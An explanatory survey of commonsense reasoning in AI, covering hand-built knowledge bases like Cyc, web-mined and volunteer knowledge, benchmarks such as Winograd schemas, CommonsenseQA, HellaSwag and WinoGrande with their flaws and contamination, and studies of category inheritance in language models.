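# Commonsense reasoning in AI systems: categories, the effects of actions, and everyday psychology

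## What commonsense reasoning is and why it is hard to automate

Commonsense reasoning means using knowledge that nearly everyone has to draw obvious, though not guaranteed, conclusions about everyday situations. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to give computers this ability since the late 1950s, and for most of that time progress was slow. Three questions, about a category, an action and a person's mind, show how much unstated knowledge people can use to answer even an easy question.

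*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives this example: "How many thumbs did the mother of Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother have?" Probably nobody ever wrote the answer down, but nobody needs to look it up, because she was human, and humans have two thumbs unless something unusual has happened to them.

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Answering requires knowing that pins are hard and pointed, that carrots are softer, and that a pointed object leaves a hole when it goes into a softer solid.

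A parent watching a daughter take her first step is almost certainly smiling. Lenat and Marcus spell out six premises behind that conclusion: a daughter is one of a person's children; people love their children; a first step is a significant accomplishment; someone who sees an event knows who did what; people are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something; and happy people smile. Each premise has exceptions, so the conclusion is very likely but not certain.

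Such premises make up commonsense knowledge. Davis (1990), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, describes this knowledge as what every schoolchild knows about the world, and counts the methods for making obvious inferences from it as part of common sense too. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. On their account, someone who could win a trivia game about whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow might still lack common sense, because it requires bringing the right fact to mind when something unexpected happens.

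An AI system can have a fact and still fail to draw a simple inference from it. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT gave them the fact that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then answered that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

### McCarthy's programme

In his 1959 paper "Programs with Common Sense", John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a way to build both halves into a machine. His program, the advice taker, would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal logical language and decide what to do by deducing consequences from them. A user could improve it just by telling it things. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, repeats the original criterion that a program has common sense if it works out on its own a wide enough range of the direct consequences of what it already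 knows and what a user tells it.

The 1959 paper uses the example of someone at a desk at home who has to get to the airport. From premises such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), the program should derive a first move, do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk to the car."

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was unimpressed by the example. He complained that it left out details, such as what time the plane leaves and why one wouldn't take a taxi or cancel the flight. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still need a way to pick out the few that serve as premises for the problem at hand. McCarthy replied that the example was meant to expose the kinds of reasoning involved, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale. He also pointed out that nobody remembers a separate sentence for every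 pair of places in the county between which one can drive. People and programs must both work such things out from more general knowledge.

Bar-Hillel's question has held up better than his taxi example. Three decades later, McCarthy himself described the advice taker as still far from realizable, and gave much the same reason why everyday problems differ from scientific ones. An astronomer computing an orbit knows in advance that a planet's chemistry is irrelevant, but someone solving an everyday problem usually doesn't know in advance which facts to ignore.

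### Supplying the knowledge: experts, the web and volunteers

The largest attempt to write down commonsense knowledge by hand is Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what his team entered: nobody eats while asleep; other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, leave such facts out because stating them would confuse or insult the audience. Lenat concluded that a machine could not learn them by reading, since it would need them to understand what it read.

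Cyc's staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the head belongs to the horse. Change "head" to "roof" and the wet thing is part of the barn. So the staff would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then push each statement up to the most general form that still usually held, such as "animals have heads". They wrote the results in formal logic. The premise that people love their children becomes

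∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

which reads: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. To answer the question about the smiling parent, the program assumes that the parent is *not* smiling and combines premises until it reaches a contradiction. It can then display the whole chain of steps as its explanation.

By 1995 the project had taken about a hundred person-years and held roughly a million such statements. Lenat and Marcus put the later totals at tens of millions of statements and 2,000 person-years. Cycorp, the company behind the system, lists more than 25 million statements and 1.5 million concepts. These are the developers' own counts. Lenat had called the exact number a red herring, and he had a point, because one general rule about biological classification replaced something like a hundred million separate rules, one for each pair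 of common species, such as the rule that moose are not mice.

Speed was one limit, because general-purpose deduction is extremely slow in a logic rich enough to express ordinary English. Cyc's engineers switched off their general theorem prover after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The system relied instead on over 1,100 specialized reasoning modules, each fast on a narrow kind of problem.

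Outsiders also could not tell how well Cyc worked. Davis and Marcus found no published systematic evaluation after thirty years, and very few published examples of Cyc doing commonsense reasoning. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report that work on Cyc continues but that restrictions on access have prevented an open community from forming. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at 200 million dollars and sees no evidence of general intelligence. Secrecy weakens that verdict a little, because it hides successes as well as failures. But a review of the wider field, *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), also concludes that this tradition, including Cyc, has not produced a commonsense reasoner of substantial breadth.

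Other researchers tried to collect the knowledge automatically from the web. A program that finds the phrase "pianists such as Evgeny Kissin and Yuja Wang" can classify both people as pianists without understanding anything else on the page. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, started running in January 2010. Five years later it had gathered 89 million candidate facts and rated about two million of them high-confidence. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus found that it had 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem". When they asked another web-mining system what is made of wood, its top twenty answers included "furniture", but also "this one" and "all". Better pattern-matching might remove the most nonsensical entries, but it could do less about Lenat's original point that much of this knowledge stays implicit, so a program may not find it stated in text. *Dimensions of Commonsense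 Knowledge* (2021) makes the same point about modern language software.

The Open Mind Common Sense project asked volunteers online for everyday facts that people tend not to write down unprompted. Their statements went into ConceptNet, a network of concepts joined by labelled links such as "a car is *used for* driving". *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) reports over 21 million links, though 18.1 million came from the online dictionary Wiktionary rather than from the volunteers.

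The volunteers' answers made much more sense than the web miners' did, but they didn't separate meanings as carefully as a reasoning program needs. In a fragment of an earlier version that Davis and Marcus examined, "cook" stood for both a profession and an activity, and the network listed both cooks and cakes as *used for* satisfying hunger. A robot that took this literally might serve a person as food. Because each link joins only two items, the network also can't show who benefits, such as that a restaurant satisfies the customer's hunger and makes money for the owner.

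### Five obstacles

This record has causes beyond bad luck with particular projects. Davis and Marcus name five obstacles that any approach, including learning from text, would have to overcome.

Many of the relevant domains are poorly understood. Researchers have to work out a theory of how people judge one another, or of what a child knows about living things, before they can program it. Little such work existed in 2015 for everyday biology, social institutions and much of everyday psychology.

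Simple-looking situations also have a lot of logical structure. In *The Godfather*, a film producer named Woltz wakes to find the severed head of his horse in his bed, and the audience understands the threat at once. Written out, that understanding involves what the lawyer Tom Hagen foresaw Woltz would realize about what Hagen could do to him if he refused to cooperate. This includes several nested mental states, a purpose and two hypotheticals. Davis and Marcus say nobody knew, even in principle, how to represent some of these relations in a form a computer could use.

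Commonsense reasoning is also hard to automate because everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain. People rely on rules that have exceptions, unreliable reports, resemblance to earlier cases, and the absence of news (if the flight had changed, the airline would have written). Researchers developed separate theories for many of these patterns, but how to make them work together across ordinary situations remained unsolved.

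The fourth obstacle is the long tail of rare cases. A few situations come up constantly, but the enormous number of rare ones together make up a large share of what a system encounters. Suppose a guest asks a robot waiter for a glass of wine, and the glass that the robot picks up has a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour the wine, but text that mentions this is probably rare. Presumably a sensible robot would infer the answer from broader knowledge about insects, hygiene and guests, but then the difficulty lies in acquiring that knowledge and making the inference. Long tails also make early progress misleading, because a system that handles the common cases looks promising at first and then improves more and more slowly.

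The last obstacle is choosing the right level of abstraction, which the carrot and pin example also illustrates. A rule about pins and carrots in particular would miss too many cases to be worth storing. A rule about pushing sharp objects into other objects seems better, since it might also cover nails in wood, staples in paper and a spade in the ground, but if it is too broad it will get some cases wrong. A finger through a knitted mitten is a less clear case, and a pin in water makes a hole that fills at once.

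Davis and Marcus add a reason that is mostly about incentives. Because of the long tail of infrequent cases, a system that can do only a little commonsense reasoning is not very useful, so most of the benefit comes only after most of the work is done. Software projects that produce useful results at every stage attract support more easily.

Reasoning with taxonomies and reasoning about actions were counted among the successes in automating commonsense reasoning, but both relied on narrow assumptions. Inference from categories works well for animals, which fit into a tidy tree, but much less well for people. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy, and it is unclear which of these are categories and which are only properties. The theory of action worked well for a world in which one event happens at a time, nothing changes without an event,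 every outcome is fixed in advance, there is a single actor, and the reasoner knows everything relevant. Researchers had extended the theory beyond several of these limits, but connecting it to ordinary stories or to cooking a dinner remained difficult.

### Language models and the present puzzle

A large language model (LLM) gets its knowledge from text rather than from rules written by people. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. During training, a procedure compares these predictions with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more likely, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training usually teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

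This offers a partial way around Lenat's objection. Hardly anyone writes that you must be awake to eat, but many stories have people wake up and then have breakfast, and a network that learns this pattern predicts such stories better. An engineer also doesn't have to decide how general the rule about pins should be. However, nobody can read off which rule, if any, the training has produced. Chaudhri and colleagues observe that an LLM's knowledge is mostly implicit and that it has been hard to formally guarantee when the model will use it. Bar-Hillel's question about choosing the relevant facts remains, and it now applies to the network's internal workings.

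Two later techniques affect how a model uses the facts it has. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason in written steps before it answers. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so an intermediate result such as "she was human" is available when it answers. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a long series of such steps before it answers. Developers typically have it attempt many problems and reinforce the reasoning that ends in a correct answer. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result.

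As of late 2026, AI systems help prove famous theorems but can still miss questions that most adults find easy.

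## How common sense is tested and what the scores can show

Researchers measure how often an AI system misses easy questions by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an answer key. Most commonsense benchmarks are multiple choice so that a program can mark thousands of answers. A score means little unless we also know what score guessing would produce and how well people do on the same items.

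### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the best-known of these tests in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history, and Ernest Davis had written most of the items himself. Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
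- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The tester picks one of the two sentences at random and asks what is too large or too small. Guessing gets 50% right on average, and people get about 95%.

The pairing matters even though the system sees only one of the two sentences. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose "suitcase" whichever sentence it sees. That answer is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so the program's expected score is 50%. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes.

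Pairing can't remove associations with the word that changes, so the writer has to avoid them. Levesque's rules exclude "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They also exclude a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. Both sentences in a pair must also sound so natural that a reader wouldn't notice any ambiguity. Davis could write about three pairs an hour. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers use the first 273.

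For several years the test seemed very hard. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. Language models then improved quickly, reaching 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. A language model can answer this kind of question by comparing two versions of the sentence, one with "the trophy" in place of "it" and one with "the suitcase", and choosing the more probable one. Researchers had also fine-tuned the successful models, meaning they had trained them further on similar pronoun puzzles.

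Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving these puzzles does not show a general ability to reason with common sense. Part of their evidence is that 37 of the 273 sentences break Levesque's rule about associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more than about repairing trees. But these sentences can't account for much of the 90%, since a model that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%. They also cite experiments in which scores dropped significantly after other researchers tightened the scoring and changed the form of the task and the training. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that clever engineers would find techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

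### Larger tests and adversarial filtering

A few hundred sentences are enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 95%, but they cover only a small part of what people know. The next tests were much larger, and their designers paid online workers to write or check the items.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) created the *CommonsenseQA* test from ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts that volunteers helped to build. They took a concept such as "river" and three others with the same link to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which can all be found along a river. A worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. One asks where to stand to watch falling water and stay dry (the bridge). Because the options are so alike, the topic alone doesn't give the answer away. Each question also has two more wrong answers, making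 five options, so guessing would score about 20%. People scored 88.9% on the 12,247 questions, and the best model in 2018, a version of Google's BERT, scored 55.9%. Junias and Pacheco (2026) report in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scores 72.2% without any training on the test's own questions.

In a test called SWAG, people and models read a description of an event and chose which of four endings came next. People scored 88%, and BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) then trained BERT on the endings alone. It still chose correctly 74.8% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. A fairly weak language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognize that model's style.

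HellaSwag replaced an earlier test, SWAG. In one item, a woman chases a dog around outside, trying to bathe it, and the right ending has her getting the dog wet before it runs off again. HellaSwag used adversarial filtering, a method introduced with SWAG, but with stronger models to find harder wrong endings.

First, a language model writes many wrong endings for each description. The researchers divide the items at random into two parts and train a second model on one part to tell human endings from machine-written ones. They run this detector on the other part and replace the machine-written endings it spots easily with others from the supply. They repeat the process with a new random split and a new detector each time, until the detector's accuracy levels off. Finally, people read the remaining wrong endings, and the researchers replace any that sound realistic. People scored 95.6% on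 the finished test, and the largest version of BERT, the best model the researchers tried in 2019, scored 47.3%.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applies a related filter to sentences in the style of Levesque's. The researchers had workers write about 38,000 pairs of sentences, and kept the 53,000 individual questions that other workers found clear. They used 6,000 of these to fine-tune a language model, which then turned each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. Next they trained 64 very simple classifiers to guess answers from these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and tested each one on the remainder. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the guesses about it were right. Each round removed up to 500 of the most guessable questions, and the rounds continued until fewer than 500 qualified.

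The filter caught patterns that a person checking one question at a time would probably miss. In one discarded pair, the first sentence is that William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is very weak. The second sentence replaces "weak" with "strong". A model can work out who "he" is by matching the unflattering word with the unflattering description, without knowing anything about climbing.

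WinoGrande's filter left only 12,282 questions. It sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so about a third of the remaining questions have no partner and lack the protection that pairing gave the original test. People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande, and the best model its designers tried in 2019 scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later results, including 87.5% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

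### Clues in the answers and mistakes in the key

HellaSwag scores also rose, but adversarial filtering removes only what the detector used at the time can identify. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiment on HellaSwag, giving models the four endings without the description. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 32B, which Alibaba released in 2024, chose the right ending about 92% of the time with the description and about 70% without it.

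The wrong endings explain much of this. The auditors had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, examine all 10,042 public validation items, and it found wildly implausible wording among the wrong endings in 85.1% of the items. One ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which a model can reject whatever the question is.

The 68% figure is easy to over-read, because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the description. The right ending may be the most sensible one with or without it. The description still added 22 percentage points to Qwen's score, but the 92% score alone doesn't show that Qwen could reach 70% without it. WinoGrande did better on this check. Without the sentence, Gemma 3 12B fell to 49.8%, about the score expected from guessing, although it scored only 58.9% with the sentence.

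The audit also found that more than one ending fits in 8.0% of the items, and that the supposedly right ending is illogical in 3.2%. Gemini assigned these labels, but in a sample that people also checked, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Faulty items can lower or raise a score. If two endings fit, a sensible answer may count as wrong, and if none fits, a model can earn the point by picking the least bad one. So a gap of two or three points between strong models may be due more to errors in the answer key than to differences between the models.

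### Disagreement about what is common sense

Even a careful answer key depends on people agreeing about the answers. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested whether they do in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). Each of 2,046 people rated 50 short statements from a set of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. In SciTechDaily, Watts said of common sense, "We very often disagree with each other about what it says."

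The answers to the two questions give a consensus score and an awareness score. Consensus runs from 0% for an evenly split vote to 100% for a unanimous one, and awareness measures how well people predicted the majority. For the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected others to agree, an awareness of 95%. The combined score is the geometric mean, √(0.73 × 0.95), or about 83%.

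In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) gave the same statements to 35 language models and scored each model as if it were a human participant. A model scored well if it agreed with the human majority and correctly predicted what that majority would be. Twenty-five models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, outscored only about a third.

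People were not very consistent either. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves and scored every statement in each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each statement had only about a dozen ratings in each half. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.43.

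These results are a problem for any test that treats one person's answer as the truth, and Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new raters overturned up to a quarter of a benchmark's labels. The results are less relevant to physical questions, such as whether a trophy fits in a suitcase, because almost two thirds of the statements were opinions. Some were sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people accepted. People agreed more on plain facts and on statements about the physical world, and nearly all the models did better on those too.

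### Leaked questions and the Alice problem

Benchmarks are usually public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model may then get an item right because that item was in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out when a company doesn't publish its training data. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that contamination explains their HellaSwag results, because the models often gave the same answers without the description, including the wrong ones.

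Researchers can look for contamination by changing an item's details while keeping its structure and difficulty the same. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a problem about a girl called Alice. If she has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If the numbers change, the answer is still one more than Alice's number of sisters.

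Changing the numbers should therefore make no difference, but GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, over 60 attempts at each. Averaged over four versions, GPT-4o scored 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most of the other models scored below 40%. The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is again seven, and the models mostly got it right whatever the numbers were. So they could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably count her as her brother's sister.

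The Alice problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version but did badly on a close variant, with both an Alice and a Bob, that the researchers had not yet published. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem, it also scored high on the original and far lower on the variant. This shows that leaked questions could have produced Claude's results but does not establish that they did. A month is a short time for a problem to get into the training data of a finished model.

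Reasoning models did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, though its accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70% across three versions and varied little. Another reasoning model solved 94% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 0.3% of the problems about friends. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't show how the best systems of late 2026 would perform. Every version also comes from a handful of similar templates, which is an acknowledged limitation of the design.

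### Questions that need more steps than they seem to

An overall score can also combine easy items with harder ones that look just as easy. CommonsenseQA asks "Where do all animals live?" and offers the options the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Some animals live in meadows and zoos, so the correct answer depends on noticing the word "all".

In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much unstated knowledge a question requires. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out several lines of reasoning for each question and kept the correct one that used the fewest separate facts. They scored the question's difficulty by counting the facts in that reasoning that the question did not already contain. Without written reasoning, Llama answered 84.1% of the easiest third of CommonsenseQA correctly and 59.3% of the hardest third, a gap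 of 24.8 points. Further training on such questions roughly halved the gap.

This is somewhat circular because the same model rated the questions' difficulty and took the test, and it may write more about questions it finds hard. But a different model, Gemma 2 9B, also scored lower on the questions rated harder, falling from 87.3% to 67.7%. It seems likely, then, that two models with the same total score could differ a good deal in what they know and how well they combine it.

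Junias and Pacheco explicitly combined answers to 4,999 CommonsenseQA questions. They had a language model write new plausible and implausible answers, then joined these in pairs with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". When a question asks where someone might go to be where the people are, "local events and social venues" is a right answer because both places are plausible. For "neither/nor", the right option has two implausible parts.

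Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, got 82.5% of the "and" questions right, 69.8% of the "or" questions and only 39.9% of the "neither/nor" questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 14.0% of the "neither/nor" questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake. When asked where one buys a glass of wine, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen", apparently because the answer mentioned a restaurant, despite the "neither". Three worked examples in the prompt did not help the Llama models.

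The test's own answer key contains errors. When people checked a sample, they found only 73.6% of the "neither/nor" labels accurate, so even a perfect reasoner would lose points. Small models that the researchers trained on the test's questions matched the key about 93% of the time on the unchecked half. If that half has a similar share of bad labels, those models must have learned many of the mistakes.

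### What a low score can miss

People also did worse on some of these questions, scoring 70% on both "or" and "neither/nor", though there were only ten questions of each kind. HellaSwag is a clearer case. Human accuracy on its video-caption items was 60% before people removed the realistic wrong endings and 94% afterwards. Filtering for items that models get wrong also picks up items with no clear answer. Later tests designed to catch models with trick questions, such as SimpleBench and BrainBench, need human scores for the same reason.

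Scores also depend on how the question is asked. Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 92% on HellaSwag when researchers gave it all four endings and had it name one, but about 84% when they compared the probabilities it gave to each ending separately. Someone who tested GPT-4 only on the version of the Alice problem where it did worst would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

Junias and Pacheco required the models they tested to reply with a single letter, which left no room for written steps. They tried chain-of-thought prompting only on Llama 3.1 8B, where it did not help with "neither/nor" questions. When they instead asked that model about each possible answer separately, it judged 79% of them correctly. A simple program then applied the "neither/nor" rule to those judgments, which raised accuracy on the full four-option questions from 13.9% to 46.8%. The model had more of the necessary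 knowledge than its original score suggested, but it had not combined that knowledge when it answered the whole question at once.

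## Inferring properties from category membership

Someone who knows that Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother was human can conclude that she had two thumbs. This is property inheritance, in which a member or subcategory of a category gets that category's properties. Programs could do this reliably long before language models existed, provided someone had first written down the categories.

### Relations and inferences in a taxonomy

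A taxonomy is a set of categories and individuals, together with the relations between them. Davis and Marcus describe three basic relations, which a few animals are enough to illustrate:

- **Instance:** Lassie is an instance of Dog.
- **Subset:** Dog is a subset of Mammal, and Mammal is a subset of Animal.
- **Disjoint:** Dog and Cat are disjoint, which means that nothing is both.

A programmer can also attach properties to a category, such as "furry" to Mammal. Transitivity is the inference that follows the links upward. Lassie is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so Lassie is a mammal, and by the same reasoning she is an animal. Inheritance brings properties back down. Mammals are furry, so dogs are furry, and so is Lassie. In symbols, for an individual x, categories A and B, and a property P:

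if x ∈ A and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ B

if x ∈ B and every member of B has P, then x has P

To check whether Lassie is furry, a program starts at Lassie and follows links upward until it reaches a category marked "furry" or runs out of links. Someone adding a new breed of dog only has to link it to "dog", and the breed then inherits every property of dogs, mammals and animals.

If two categories are disjoint, a system can infer that a member of one is not a member of the other. Lassie is a dog and no dog is a cat, so she isn't a cat. Subcategories of disjoint categories are also disjoint, so if nothing is both a mammal and a bird, then no dog is a robin. Cyc's single general rule about biological classification relied on this.

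The instance and subset relations are easy to confuse because English uses "is a" for both. Lassie is a dog, and the dog is a species, but Lassie is not a species. The inference fails because Dog is an instance of Species, not a subset of it.

These inferences are safe only if the property holds for every member. Some birds, such as penguins, can't fly, so the rule that birds fly has to be a weaker kind. Inference is also easiest when the categories form a tree, where any two are either disjoint or one contains the other. Galileo's categories don't form a tree, because "physicist" and "native of Pisa" overlap without either containing the other. A program can still infer that he has the properties of each, but it can't assume that belonging to one rules out the other. Abstract categories are harder to separate. Someone writing a theory of stories might want the categories Event, Action, Process,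 Development and Incident, but it isn't clear where one ends and the next begins.

Ordinary speakers don't always treat categories as transitive either. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* cites folk classifications of plants in which a scrub oak is an oak, and an oak is a kind of tree, but a scrub oak is not a tree. It also cites research in which English and Mexican Spanish words for drinking vessels, such as "mug" and "cup", didn't fit into a hierarchy. A program that applied the rules strictly would get some everyday usage wrong.

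### Whether people use a hierarchy or similarity

In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory works rather like the program that climbs from Lassie to Mammal. In their account, people store categories in a hierarchy and infer what they haven't stored directly. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic note in *Semantic Memory Redux* that the evidence has mostly been about how long people take to confirm sentences. For example, if climbing the hierarchy takes time, people should be slower to confirm that a canary is an animal than that it is a bird.

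People don't treat all members of a category alike. In 1975 Eleanor Rosch published 209 English speakers' ratings of how typical 565 items were of their categories. They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs as more typical furniture than clocks. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) reviews evidence that people also confirm sentences about typical members faster. A simple hierarchy doesn't predict this difference in speed, since robins and penguins are both one step below birds.

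Typicality also affects what people infer. Daniel Osherson and colleagues showed this in 1990 using properties that their participants knew nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones, so that they had to judge by how the animals are related. People found "robins have this property, so all birds do" a stronger argument than the same argument about penguins. Both arguments are uncertain because they generalize from one kind of bird to all birds, but the preference is reasonable because a robin is probably a better guide to other birds.

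Steven Sloman's 1998 results are harder to reconcile with a hierarchy, because he tested inferences from a category to its subcategories. People were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. If they had just looked up the category, they should have been equally confident about both. Sloman concluded that people may compare the two categories and extend the property if the categories are similar enough, without consulting a stored hierarchy at all. This usually gives the same answers as inheritance.

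### Early tests on language models

If a language model has learned anything about categories from text, this should show in the probabilities it assigns to words. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz measured the probability that a range of early models assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for other birds and nine more of Rosch's categories. Typical members tended to get higher probabilities, but the correlation with human ratings of typicality was only 0.24 to 0.41. A simple program that counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did nearly as well as some of the smaller networks, so part of the effect probably comes from which phrases are common.

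In *COMPS*, the same three researchers (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) then tested inheritance, starting with lists of properties that people had given for everyday concepts. The lists had gaps, as Lenat would have expected, with "can breathe" appearing for only 6 of 152 animals. After filling the gaps by hand, the researchers had 3,645 properties, which they used to make 49,280 pairs of concepts in which one concept has a given property and the other lacks it. For example, a model gets the pair of robin and penguin right if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". Guessing would score 50%.

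The largest of the 22 models tested, GPT-J, has six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Accuracy was as much as 25 points lower when the wrong concept was similar to the right one than when it was chosen at random. For "has striped patterns", the right concept is a zebra, and the alternatives include a horse, which is closely related, and a bat, which was chosen at random. GPT-J did best overall, but it chose the right concept over all four kinds of alternative only 53% of the time.

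Adding an invented word made the task a test of inheritance. The models compared "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same sentences using "penguin" instead of "robin". No model could have memorized facts about wugs, yet average accuracy was 68.9%, slightly above the 67.1% for plain sentences about the same animals. However, "robin" and "fly" still appear close together in the correct version, so a model could choose it just by associating the two words.

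To rule this out, the researchers put both animals in every item. In one version, a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and the model has to assign "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the penguin came first, and to 47.2%, no better than guessing, when it came between the robin and the conclusion. The larger models that read from left to right did much worse than guessing, and GPT-J fell as far as 26.2 points below 50%. They consistently gave the property to whichever creature the text had mentioned last. A smaller test of GPT-3 models, including one with 175 billion parameters, also produced scores below chance.

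These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models had learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions, and the researchers gave them no examples of the task. Misra and colleagues also didn't test people on the items with two invented words, so it is unclear how much the extra sentence would distract a human reader.

### Category and similarity in later models

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) examines the dispute between Sloman and the hierarchy theorists in four instruction-trained models. It asks the models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Since "daxable" means nothing, the answer can only depend on how a model relates dogs to corgis.

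In half of the 4,032 questions, the second category was a kind of the first. In the rest it wasn't, and the researchers chose half of those second categories for being similar to the first and half for being dissimilar. They made two sets of questions, using two measures of similarity. One measure comes from experiments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. By this measure, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would make mistakes. The other comes from the contexts in which words appear in text.

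The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for true members, or "no" a higher probability than "yes" for non-members. They also calculated how closely the probability of "yes" tracked similarity.

| Model | Correct, odd-one-out set | Correlation with similarity | Correct, text-based set | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 84% | 0.26 |
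| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 84% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 86% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 90% | 0.34 |

Category membership mostly determined whether "yes" or "no" was more probable, and similarity raised or lowered the probability of "yes". On average, the models favored "yes" for true members, even those unlike the rest of their category. They favored "no" for most non-members, though Llama 3 tended to answer "yes" for non-members that people judged similar. The lower probability of "yes" for unusual members may be partly reasonable, because the question uses the wording "birds are daxable" rather than "all birds are daxable", and English speakers often use the first form for rules with exceptions.

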